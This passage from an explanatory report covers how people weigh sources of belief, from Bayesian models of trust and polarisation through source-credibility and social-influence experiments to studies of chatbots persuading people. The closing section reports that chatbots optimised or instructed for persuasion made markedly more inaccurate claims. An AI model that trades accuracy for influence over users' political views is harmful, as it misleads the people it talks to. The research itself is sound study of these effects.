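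The order of the reports also matters in these simulations, which is a sign of an error. After a report that the listener can't check, evidence against the claim is also evidence against the source's reliability, and vice versa. A listener who remembers only a separate number for each loses that link.

These simulations used a model by Erik Olsson, in which a listener may think that a source is wrong more often than right and treat its reports as evidence for the opposite. Bovens and Hartmann's basic model doesn't allow this, because its worst possible source is uninformative. Collins and colleagues found that people believed a claim less after learning that it came from an unreliable speaker, such as a drug addict giving medical advice. This fits Olsson's model better. However, participants first rated the claims without any source and may have imagined an ordinary speaker. If so, the drop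 in belief shows only that the actual speaker was less reliable than they had assumed.

If people do treat distrusted sources this way, the same report can push two people further apart. *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* (Olsson, 2020) gives an example with two people, John and Mary. John thinks a claim is 25% likely and expects the source to be right 46% of the time, while Mary thinks it is 75% likely and expects the source to be right 54% of the time. When the source asserts the claim, John drops to about 22% and Mary rises to about 78%. In similar simulations where the source kept repeating the claim, one agent became almost certain it was false and the other almost certain it was true.

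Groups can also become certain together. In Olsson's *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (2013), simulated people who trusted one another and leaned slightly towards a claim discussed it for ten rounds without new evidence from outside. Nearly all became certain it was true. Their trust in one another also grew, because each kept hearing others agree.

Researchers dispute whether such results show rational people going wrong. *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents* (Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel, 2018) simulated 285 kinds of group, all of which polarised to some degree, even when trust stayed fixed. It concluded that the simulated people were not fully rational, because disagreement never made them doubt their own ability to investigate. Olsson replies that this lack of self-doubt can't be the cause, because groups polarise even when nobody investigates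 anything. He argues that they polarise because people can treat a source as systematically wrong, and that doing so can be rational.

Olsson adds that polarisation can bring a group closer to the truth. In one of his examples, Mary starts with a belief of 0.75 in a true claim and John with 0.1, and they end close to 1 and 0. Their average belief in the truth rises from 0.425 to 0.5. But this improvement depends on the measure. The average squared distance from the truth, which penalises confident errors more heavily, worsens from 0.44 to 0.5. John has also moved from doubting something true to being sure that it is false. It is hard to see this as a success for John's way of weighing sources, even if each step was consistent with the last.

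*Rational Polarization* objects instead that the simulated people in such models are too limited to support conclusions about rational people. In its own model, groups polarise because people share only their best evidence and communicate with few others. The safest conclusion is that adjusting trust in a source by how well its claims fit one's beliefs is reasonable as a stopgap, but listeners occasionally need to see actual outcomes to correct that trust.

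### How much weight people give advice

Psychologists study how people actually weigh sources in judge-advisor experiments. A participant, the judge, makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the resident guesses the lane will save 4 minutes, the engineer says 10, and the resident settles on 6. She moved 2 of the 6 minutes between the two estimates, so the weight is 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she averaged the two estimates, and 1 that she adopted the engineer's. The measure doesn't work when the adviser agrees with the person's first estimate, because the denominator is zero, so it misses any confidence people gain from agreement.

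Yaniv and Kleinberger found in 2000 that judges gave more weight to their own estimates than to an adviser's, a tendency they called egocentric discounting. Bonaccio and Dalal's 2006 review describes it as a common finding. One explanation is that judges know the reasons for their own estimates but not for the adviser's.

Discounting advice does the most harm when the adviser is much more accurate than the judge. If the two are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging the two estimates cuts the judge's expected squared error by 50%, and moving only a third of the way toward the advice cuts it by nearly as much, 44%. If the adviser's expected squared error is instead a quarter of the judge's, the best weight on the advice is 0.8, which cuts the judge's error by 80%, while a weight of a third cuts it by only 53%.

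In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a low weight can also be reasonable. If a source flatly asserts that the lane will shorten journeys, its advice amounts to a probability of 1. A resident who thinks the source has a 50% chance of being reliable raises their own probability from 0.30 to 0.56, a weight of about 0.38. Judges who know little about an adviser may have good reason to move less than halfway toward the advice, even if the adviser turns out to be as accurate as they are.

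The model also implies that good arguments and good sources should reinforce each other, because Bayes' rule multiplies the strength of evidence instead of adding it. Collins and colleagues describe an experiment by Hahn, Harris and Corner in which people read praise for an invented energy drink. The praise was either facts and figures or anonymous opinions, and came from either a circular email or a consumer watchdog. The good arguments gained more from the good source than addition would predict.

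People taking advice give more weight to advisers with better records. According to research that Jones and colleagues review, they can sometimes identify poor advisers without feedback, for example when the advice is much less accurate than their own estimates. Participants in the researchers' own study did not manage this with chatbots. Without feedback, a chatbot that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that always argued for the right answer. The difference was too small to show that either was more persuasive.

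### How trust spreads an opinion through a group

People also take advice from others who have taken advice themselves. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of this in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the whole group's opinions, including their own. The weights represent trust and never change.

Suppose the engineer thinks it 90% likely that the bus lane will shorten journeys, while the resident and her friend both think it 30% likely. The engineer gives her own opinion a weight of 0.8 and each of the others 0.1. The resident and the friend each give the engineer 0.6, themselves 0.3 and each other 0.1. After one round the engineer is at 78% and the other two are at 66%. After two rounds they are at about 76% and 73%, and all three eventually settle at 75%.

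The simple average of their first opinions was 0.50. The result is much closer to the engineer's opinion because her first opinion has a weight of 0.75 in the final one, while each of the others' has a weight of only 0.125. Her weight is higher than the 0.6 that either of them gave her directly because, when the resident listens to her friend in the second round, she is partly listening to the engineer again and so counts the engineer's opinion twice. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the engineer is right, so a lobbyist they trusted as much would have the same influence.

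A source that never changes its answer has even more influence, and can shape a group's opinion even if no one in the group trusts it much. Suppose a group of neighbours all start at 0.3, and each gives a chatbot a weight of only 0.1 and the other neighbours the remaining 0.9. If the chatbot's answer stays at 0.9 whatever they tell it, the neighbours reach about 0.69 after ten rounds and 0.83 after twenty, and keep moving towards 0.9. Real people would probably stop earlier, because they can go back to their own evidence or lose trust in the chatbot.

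### When millions ask the same model

Averaging many people's opinions often works well because their errors differ and partly cancel out. *Individuals, Collectives, and Individuals in Collectives* (Hahn, 2023) cites a theorem showing that the squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their opinions, a measure of how much those opinions differ.

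Suppose the lane will save 6 minutes, and three people guess 2, 5 and 8. Their squared errors are 16, 1 and 4, which average 7. Subtracting the variance of their guesses, which is 6, gives the group's squared error of 1. This matches their average guess of 5, which is one minute off. Now suppose all three ask the same chatbot and adopt its answer of 8. Their average squared error falls from 7 to 4, so individuals are more accurate on average. But their guesses no longer differ, so the variance is 0 and the group's squared error rises from 1 to 4.

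Larger groups don't solve this problem. If people's errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a million opinions is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. Having everyone consult the same model could still improve a group's judgement if the model were accurate enough. But the model's remaining errors would not cancel out, and whoever changed the model could move millions of opinions in the same direction.

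Shared sources also make agreement weaker evidence for each listener. Suppose three friends tell the resident that the lane will shorten journeys, and r and a are both 0.5. If the friends are independent, she should raise her probability from 0.30 to about 0.92. If all three are repeating one chatbot's answer, she has heard only one report and should raise it only to 0.56.

In an intermediate case, each friend asked the chatbot separately. Bovens and Hartmann show that consistent reports from one instrument are some evidence that it isn't answering at random. If an unreliable chatbot made a new random guess for each user, three matching answers would justify a confidence of about 0.79. But a chatbot that has learned something false about bus lanes may repeat it to everyone, and then the second and third answers add no evidence.

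People can allow for shared sources when they know about them. Madsen and colleagues told participants that three economists had predicted a crash, and then that all three had studied at the same school and used the same theories. Belief in the crash fell, and fell further if the school had a bad reputation. When three biologists predicted that Norway's salmon population would grow, which participants already thought likely, learning about the shared school lowered belief only if the school had a bad reputation. The resident's friends may not mention that they asked a chatbot, or may have forgotten, so she needs to ask where they got their opinions before she counts them separately.

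## How people weigh experts, admired figures and friends

The resident can use probability theory to work out how much weight the engineer or her friend deserves. Researchers often study how much weight people actually give such sources by keeping a message's wording the same and changing only who seems to have said it.

### Experts and trusted publications

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students four short articles on current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Each article ended with the name of an author or publication. Some students saw the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy, while others saw it attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

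Immediately after reading, the students' opinions moved towards a trusted source's position in 23.0% of cases and towards a distrusted source's in 6.6%, after subtracting the cases in which they moved away. The students learned about as many facts from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, but distrust affected how they judged the reasoning. When students did not already agree with an article, they thought its facts justified its conclusion in 50% of cases if it was attributed to a trusted source and 37% if it was attributed to a distrusted one.

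Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Net movement towards trusted sources had fallen to about 12%, while movement towards distrusted ones had risen to 14%. Most students could still name the sources when asked, so Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students no longer thought of the source when they thought about the topic. Kelman and Hovland found in 1953 that reminding people who the speaker was restored the difference. The original result came from only 61 students and varied by topic. On the future of cinemas, for example, a gossip columnist changed slightly more opinions than *Fortune* magazine did.

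The sleeper effect is a delayed rise in the influence of a distrusted source. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets on it. Most of the experiments varied the credibility of the source, while others gave another reason for doubt, such as a note that the message was false. Right after the message, people who had a reason to accept it agreed with it more than people who had a reason to doubt it, by 0.45 to 0.49 standard deviations. When they were tested again, typically two or three weeks later, the difference was about 0.25 standard deviations.

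That happened mostly because trusted sources lost influence. People's agreement with messages they had reason to doubt rose by only 0.08 standard deviations, the same amount as among people who had read no message. Agreement rose clearly only when people learned the reason for doubt after the message and were well placed to think about the message, for instance because the issue affected them or they had read it more than once. They had probably absorbed the arguments before they learned that they should be suspicious.

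Hovland and Weiss could not tell whether trusted names had raised agreement or distrusted names had lowered it, because every article had a name on it. Kumkale and Albarracín had data on messages without a named source, which moved people by about 0.55 standard deviations compared with no message. Adding a credible source raised agreement by another 0.09, too little to distinguish from no effect, while adding a reason for doubt lowered it by about 0.3. That drop had almost disappeared by the later test.

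In these experiments, people were persuaded mostly by the message, and the source mattered mainly when it gave them a reason for doubt. Kumkale and Albarracín assume that readers considered unlabelled sources credible, much as non-reductionists say hearers are entitled to do. However, most participants were students reading texts that university researchers gave them, so they may have trusted the researchers. Someone who finds an unsigned leaflet about the bus lane on her doormat might be more suspicious.

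### When expertise counts

An expert's name also matters more to some listeners than to others. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) had 145 University of Missouri students listen to a proposal that final-year students must pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. They varied the arguments and the source separately, and the proposal supposedly came from either a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. Some students heard that the change might come the following year, and others that it would come in ten years.

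Everyone heard either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. One weak argument was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

When the exam was ten years away, students who thought the proposal came from the commission were about 0.7 standard deviations more favourable than those who thought it came from the high school class. Strong arguments made a difference of about 0.3, which was not statistically reliable. When the exam might apply to the students themselves, strong arguments made a difference of 1.1 and the commission's name only about 0.1. The two-route theory predicts this pattern, although the experiments with Mr Whittaker's long résumé later reversed it.

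The arguments had a large effect partly because the researchers chose weak ones that had mostly provoked objections in an earlier test. Students rated the quality of the strong arguments 8.9 out of 11 and the weak ones 4.5. They saw much less difference between the two sources, rating their qualifications 6.8 and 5.7. A more impressive expert or less absurd weak arguments might have produced a different result.

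The ratings also show that the researchers hadn't fully separated the argument from the source. Students who heard strong arguments rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6, compared with 4.9 among those who heard weak ones. Strong arguments raised the speaker's apparent expertise more than naming a Princeton professor as the source did. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, by contrast, the same reasoning looked better when it came from a trusted source.

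*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004), a review of five decades of research, found that credible sources usually persuade more than less credible ones, but that credibility reduces persuasion under some conditions. This seems to happen when the audience already agrees. In a 1978 experiment by Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt, people who already favoured a proposal supported it more when its advocate was less credible. The researchers proposed that these listeners thought of more supporting arguments themselves when they felt the speaker might not make the case well.

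People can also find a source more credible without changing other beliefs that influence what they do. *Social Media Health Information Formats and Endometriosis Treatment-Seeking Intentions* describes an experiment in which nearly 1,500 participants saw an Instagram post from either the World Health Organization or an anonymous user. They rated the WHO as more credible, but its name had no detectable effect on how they thought others viewed surgery for endometriosis, or on their confidence that they could get the surgery.

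### Why people listen to those they admire

People also listen to champions and film stars on subjects where they have no special knowledge. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White offered an explanation in *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001). They begin by noting that learning from others is usually quicker and safer than trial and error, but works only if learners choose good people to copy. Natural selection should therefore have favoured learners who could recognise skill and stay close to skilled people.

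Skilled people have little reason to let everyone watch them, so learners offer something in return, such as praise, help or gifts. Henrich and Gil-White call the resulting status "prestige" and distinguish it from "dominance", which people gain by threatening others. Because followers gather around skilled people, newcomers who can't yet judge skill can save time by copying whoever receives the most attention and respect.

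This theory predicts that prestigious people will be influential even on matters outside their expertise. A young runner can see that a champion wins, but not whether she wins because of her training, her breakfast or her parents. Copying all of her habits may be easier than finding out which ones matter. Someone who sees only the crowd around her knows even less, because the crowd suggests that she is worth copying but doesn't show what she is good at.

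There is some evidence that admired figures can influence how people vote. The economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore studied the television host Oprah Winfrey's endorsement of Barack Obama in the 2008 Democratic primaries. They used sales of her magazine and of the books she recommended to estimate her popularity in each county, and concluded that her endorsement had won him about a million votes. But they could not assign Winfrey's fans to counties at random, so part of the apparent effect may have come from other differences between the counties.

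Research with young children supports only part of the theory. In *Prestige-Biased Cultural Learning*, Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) showed preschoolers two adults while bystanders watched one for ten seconds and ignored the other. The children's odds of copying the adult who had received attention were more than twice their odds of copying the other one. In a second study, children who had seen bystanders watch an adult use objects copied how she used other objects, but not which foods she liked. It seems that preschoolers can limit their admiration to a particular subject when they can see what earned it.

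### What friends pass on

Most people never meet the experts and celebrities whose opinions reach them, and often hear those opinions from someone they know. After studying the 1940 US presidential election, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues proposed a two-step flow of communication. They suggested that ideas go first from newspapers and radio to "opinion leaders", who follow a subject closely, and then from these leaders to their friends, relatives and neighbours.

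Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld tested the idea in Decatur, Illinois, and reported the results in *Personal Influence* (1955). They interviewed about 800 women about groceries, fashion, films and public affairs, and asked who had influenced their recent choices and opinions. The women often named people much like themselves, and opinion leaders came from every level of society. Katz and Lazarsfeld also concluded that a woman who led opinion on one subject was no more likely to lead it on another, which would be a problem for the theory of prestige. But Marcus and Bauer reanalyzed the figures in 1964 and found more overlap between subjects than chance would produce.

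The interviews relied on people's memories of who had influenced them, and people may notice a neighbour's remark more than a headline. The theory also makes it harder to compare experts with friends. If the resident's friend tells her what the engineer told him, she hears an expert's argument from someone she likes, and either the argument or her liking for him could change her mind.

Experiments on voting give better evidence that friends have an effect. *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment run with Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60 million users saw a reminder to vote, with a button marked "I Voted" and photographs of up to six friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 saw the reminder without the photographs, and 613,000 saw no reminder.

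The researchers then checked public voting records for some of these users. Those who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than those who saw no reminder, while the reminder without faces had no detectable effect. The faces increased the share of users who clicked the button by more, about 2 points. Some of the extra people who said they had voted therefore probably hadn't, so studies that rely on self-reports may exaggerate the influence of friends.

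The reminder also affected people through their friends. For each close friend assigned to see it with photographs, a user was about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. The researchers judged closeness by how much two people interacted on Facebook, and found no such effect on turnout from more distant friends. They estimated that the reminder produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through friends. When they repeated the experiment in 2012, turnout again rose among the close friends of people who saw the reminder.

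A personal request from a friend may make people more likely to vote. In *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, Schein, Vafa and colleagues (2021) analysed data on the 2018 US midterms from Outvote, an app for texting friends to urge them to vote. They estimated that a text raised turnout among recipients by 8.3 percentage points, one of the largest effects in research on getting people to vote. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 15.3 points. Many users didn't send the texts that the experiment called for, and the researchers had to leave out friends they couldn't reliably match to voting records.

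### Acting differently without believing differently

Neither experiment shows that friends changed anyone's beliefs. Someone who already thinks citizens should vote may go to the polls because a friend's text reminded her, or because she doesn't want to admit to him that she stayed home. In this report's terms, the second case is relational influence on an action, and her beliefs may not have changed.

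Strangers can also exert this kind of pressure. Before a 2006 primary election in Michigan, Gerber, Green and Larimer sent some households a letter listing which of their neighbours had voted in the past, and told them that an updated list would follow. Turnout was 37.8% in those households and 29.7% in households that received no letter. The 8-point difference is about as large as the estimate for texts from friends, even though the letter seemed more likely to annoy its readers than to please them.

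There is less evidence about how friends affect beliefs. In one study that did measure beliefs, Bailey, Cao and colleagues found that people were more likely to think property in their own area was a good investment, and more likely to buy a home, if they had Facebook friends in distant places where house prices had risen quickly. The study used distant friends because nearby friends see the same local market and may agree only for that reason. It suggests that friends' experiences affect beliefs about money, but it can't show whether the friends gave reasons, or whether people believed them because they were friends.

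Friends and peers may also influence people in ways that credibility doesn't capture. *Promoting Social Distancing and COVID-19 Vaccine Intentions to Mothers* compared social media messages from a government agency, news media and other parents. Mothers who judged their assigned source credible at the start were more inclined to get vaccinated nine weeks later, but this link was much weaker when the source was other parents. The researchers did not assign credibility at random, so the mothers who trusted official sources may have differed in other ways, such as already favouring vaccines more.

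### What rapport adds between strangers

Friendship is hard to study because researchers can't assign it at random, but they can send strangers to people's doors and vary how those strangers behave. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied canvassers who talked with voters in Miami for about ten minutes. The canvassers asked voters for their views without criticising them, and encouraged them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Another group of voters talked about recycling instead.

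The 501 voters then answered a series of surveys that they believed was unrelated. Those who had talked about transgender people rated them about 10 points more warmly on a scale from 0 to 100 than the other voters did, and the effect was still present three months later. That is a large effect for a ten-minute conversation with a stranger. But the conversations combined listening, personal stories, information and a request to take another person's point of view, so the experiment could not show which part had worked.

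In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman reported three more experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. In the first, some canvassers only gave arguments for including unauthorised immigrants in public programmes, while others also exchanged personal stories with voters without judging what the voters said. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. The conversations with stories reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months by 0.08 standard deviations, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. The other two experiments found effects of 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations.

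The successful conversations contained different information as well as more warmth, so these results do not show that rapport succeeds where argument fails. A story about an immigrant the canvasser knows gives the voter new facts about that person's life, even if nobody presents it as an argument. In a 2021 study, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman compared ways of using stories. Hearing about the experiences of someone in the disliked group reduced prejudice most consistently. They found much less evidence that it helped to ask people to recall a similar experience of their own, the step that had seemed important in Miami.

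Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) then tested listening by itself in *Listen for a Change?* They arranged video conversations about unauthorised immigrants between trained canvassers and about 1,500 people. The canvassers either told a persuasive story, practised attentive, nonjudgmental listening, did both or did neither. The story changed attitudes for at least five weeks. Good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser but did not make the story more persuasive.

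This is good evidence that people can like a speaker more without moving closer to the speaker's view. Canvassers may still need to be polite, because the participants had already agreed to the video call, whereas someone on a doorstep can close the door. Listening may also help in a longer relationship, where a person decides whether to come back. Ten minutes with an attentive stranger gives people only a small part of what they have with a friend.

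### Are people easily taken in?

Seeing friends' faces and hearing stories on the doorstep mostly have small effects on people, and political advertising gives even more reason to doubt that sources can easily change people's minds. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) report 59 experiments they ran during the 2016 US presidential campaign. About 34,000 people watched either campaign advertisements or an unrelated one. On average, a campaign advertisement changed opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by less than one percentage point. The effects were similar whether a candidate or an outside group had sponsored the advertisement.

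These experiments show that the sponsor's name matters little when all the sponsors are openly trying to win an election. An independent expert or a friend might still have been more persuasive. Nearly everyone had an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton by then, and people are probably easier to persuade on subjects they have rarely considered. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a later meta-analysis of source credibility in which prior knowledge and the strength of existing attitudes affected how much the source mattered.

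Dan Sperber and colleagues would expect resistance like this. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), they argue that people could not have come to depend so heavily on communication if speakers could easily mislead them. Listeners who regularly lost by listening would stop, and speakers would then gain nothing by talking. People must therefore have ways of filtering what they hear, such as judging whether the source is competent and honest, and comparing the claim with what they already believe.

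On this account, arguments are useful because listeners are vigilant. A speaker can persuade a listener who doesn't trust her by showing that the conclusion follows from things he already accepts. The engineer might not need to give an argument to a resident who trusts her, but if a resident takes her for a lobbyist, she could start from the queues he has seen himself.

Other psychologists think that people believe first and doubt later, if they doubt at all. In an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues in 1990, participants read definitions of supposed Hopi words and then learned whether each definition was true or false. Interrupting them with a distracting task made them more likely to remember false definitions as true, but not to remember true ones as false. Gilbert concluded that understanding a statement involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes extra effort.

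Sperber and colleagues reply that Gilbert's participants had no reason to care what a Hopi word meant, and learned almost nothing from being told that a definition was false. They cite a 2005 study by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, which used statements that would be informative even if false. With those statements, interruption did not make people remember false statements as true. This convincingly answers the claim that belief is always automatic, but people scrolling through news on their phones may care as little about many claims as Gilbert's participants did about Hopi words.

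Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people presume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. Levine thinks this is sensible because most of what people say is honest, though it leaves them open to the occasional liar. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review covered studies in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths without special training or aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements.

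Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, answers such critics in *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) and the book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people usually catch liars by asking whether the claim is plausible, what the speaker stands to gain and whether the speaker has been reliable before, rather than by studying faces. Most laboratory studies of lying give people little chance to do this. He also cites propaganda and advertising campaigns that failed to move audiences who weren't already inclined to agree. He thinks people are more likely to reject good information, as the judges who discounted their advisers did, than to accept bad information.

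Mercier is probably right that mass persuasion is harder than its critics and the people who sell it assume. But a listener who compares claims with what she already believes will catch only the errors that conflict with those beliefs. The sleeper effect is another difficulty, because people who rightly distrusted a source may still remember its arguments after they stop thinking about who made them. Some of Mercier's replies are also hard to test. He argues that many false beliefs, such as most rumours, have little effect on what people do, but often no one can tell which beliefs those are until someone acts on one.

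### Setting arguments against relationships

Few experiments compare the effects of arguments and sources directly. Chaiken's second experiment did, with 80 students in Toronto. Some read a case for dividing the university year into three terms from a speaker who praised the city and its students and gave one argument. Others read a case for the same change from a speaker who insulted both and gave five. Among students who thought the change was several years away, the pleasant speaker moved opinions by 4.68 points on a 15-point scale and the unpleasant one by 2.18. Among those who thought it might come soon, the unpleasant speaker moved opinions slightly more, by 3.73 points against 2.78, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

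A pleasant manner can therefore outweigh four extra arguments, at least for people with little at stake. But the students had only just read about the speaker, and a few compliments don't establish a relationship. Nearly all the experiments on experts and admired figures have the same limitation, because participants read or heard a stranger's words only once.

Arguments from strangers can change minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that in text conversations about British politics, ordinary people moved strangers' views by 4.7 percentage points and elite debaters by 8.3. Both effects are much larger than those of the advertisements. AI systems did better than both groups, and better than professional canvassers. But nobody in the study talked with a friend, so it can't show whether a friend would have done better with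 the same arguments, or just as well with worse ones.

The experiments on friends involve real relationships, but they measure voting, and their messages contained little argument that could have changed anyone's mind about a disputed fact. Their percentage-point effects aren't comparable with those from debates, because getting a willing voter to the polls is a different task from changing her opinion of a policy.

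Surveys showing that friends agree can't show that friends influence each other, because people choose friends who resemble them, and friends often read the same news and live in the same place.

A better experiment would have real friends and strangers give people the same argument, either strong or weak, about a fact the researchers could later check. It would measure what people believed as well as what they did, and test them again some weeks later. It would also need to vary how often the friend had been right before, so that the researchers could distinguish loyalty from reasonable trust in the friend's record. The Outvote study suggests this would be hard, since many of its users never sent the texts. Friends who did take part would probably put the argument in their own words, so the wording would also differ between friend and stranger.

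## Persuasion by argument in conversations with chatbots

Chatbots make it convenient to study the effect of arguments separately from the effect of a relationship. A participant who talks to a chatbot once, in an experiment, has no bond with it and no memory of its past advice. Researchers can also change one instruction and repeat the conversation with thousands of people. In most of these experiments, researchers told the chatbot which side to take, and it argued openly for that side.

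### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Much of this research follows *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. OpenAI's model GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of the belief by answering that evidence, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later.

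Pennycook concluded that evidence can persuade conspiracy believers, contrary to a common assumption. He told MIT Sloan that "evidence matters much more than we thought it did" as long as it relates to what people actually believe. Friends and relatives may rarely be able to offer such evidence, because the believer usually knows more about the theory than they do.

Participants might also have been persuaded because they thought of a computer as neutral or all-knowing. Esther Boissin and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 people. According to ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the conversations reduced belief whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human. Costello told Nautilus about another follow-up, in which participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds and tried to persuade it in return. That study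 also didn't support the idea that AI persuades people because it seems free of human bias.

So the label "AI" does not explain the effect. Other features of the source still might, because a chatbot presented as a human looks like an expert when it instantly gives fluent, detailed answers.

### What makes a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), reports the AI Security Institute experiments that Simon described. The experiments compared many ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. British adults gave 76,977 responses in conversations with 19 models about 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

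Larger models were more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computation used for a model's initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points. Later training could make a bigger difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers believe were the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. In one method, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open models achieved without it, and made a small model with eight billion parameters at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points from it. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no detectable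 difference.

The chatbot's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. A chatbot told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.3 points, while one told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Telling it to appeal to the participant's own moral values, or to use the doorstep method that Broockman and Kalla studied, worked less well than telling it only to be persuasive.

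Most of the changes that increased persuasion also increased claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to provide information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and for 75% among models with only their developers' training.

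Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, according to an automated fact-checker that mostly agreed with professional fact-checkers. But for the newer version of GPT-4o, that share fell from 78% to 62% when the model was instructed to provide information. Combining the most effective model, instruction and training would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, and 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

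These models date from May 2025 or earlier. A later study by some of the same researchers compared newer models with human persuaders. Some of the models were more accurate than the people, and others were far less accurate.

### Taking the facts away

A correlation between claims and persuasion can't show that the claims cause the persuasion. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* by telling some chatbots not to use facts. In their experiments, conducted before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, each chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates.

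*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that, in the American experiment, a conversation of about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is several times the effect of a typical political advertisement. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Their voting intentions changed less than their opinions of the candidates. The share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after talking to a chatbot that supported her, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after talking to one that supported him.

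PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that chatbots lost more than half their persuasive power when they avoided facts. In Canada, a chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of participants who intended to vote for him by 7.2 points when it used facts and by 2.5 points when it didn't. However, Lin and colleagues found that avoiding facts made no reliable difference to voting intentions for his opponent Mark Carney, or for either candidate in Poland. A chatbot that refuses to give evidence may also seem evasive, so some of the loss could come from the awkwardness of the conversation.

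In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

### Does conversation or tailoring help?

In the *Science* experiments, conversations with a chatbot changed people's opinions more than reading a message written by the same model. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them by 2.9 points more. With the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more.

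By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage in tailoring messages to the reader or in interactive exchanges meant to make people think more about the issue. Both persuaded people about as well as a generic message.

Differences in length may partly explain the disagreement about conversation. A seven-turn conversation contains far more argument than a 200-word message, so Hackenburg and colleagues may have measured the effect of extra claims as well as the effect of conversation. A fairer test would compare a conversation with a text that makes as many claims. Until someone runs that test, the safest conclusion is that conversations with current chatbots persuade more than short messages, perhaps because they are longer.

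Studies disagree less about tailoring. The *Science* experiments tried several kinds, including models trained with participants' age, gender and party, and tailoring added an average of 0.43 points on top of 8.5. A smaller study could easily miss a gain of that size. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* explains why tailoring might achieve little. Tailoring relies on different people responding differently to the same message, and researchers dispute how much they do. If the point about buses stuck in queues convinces young and old residents equally, information about a resident's age won't make a chatbot more persuasive.

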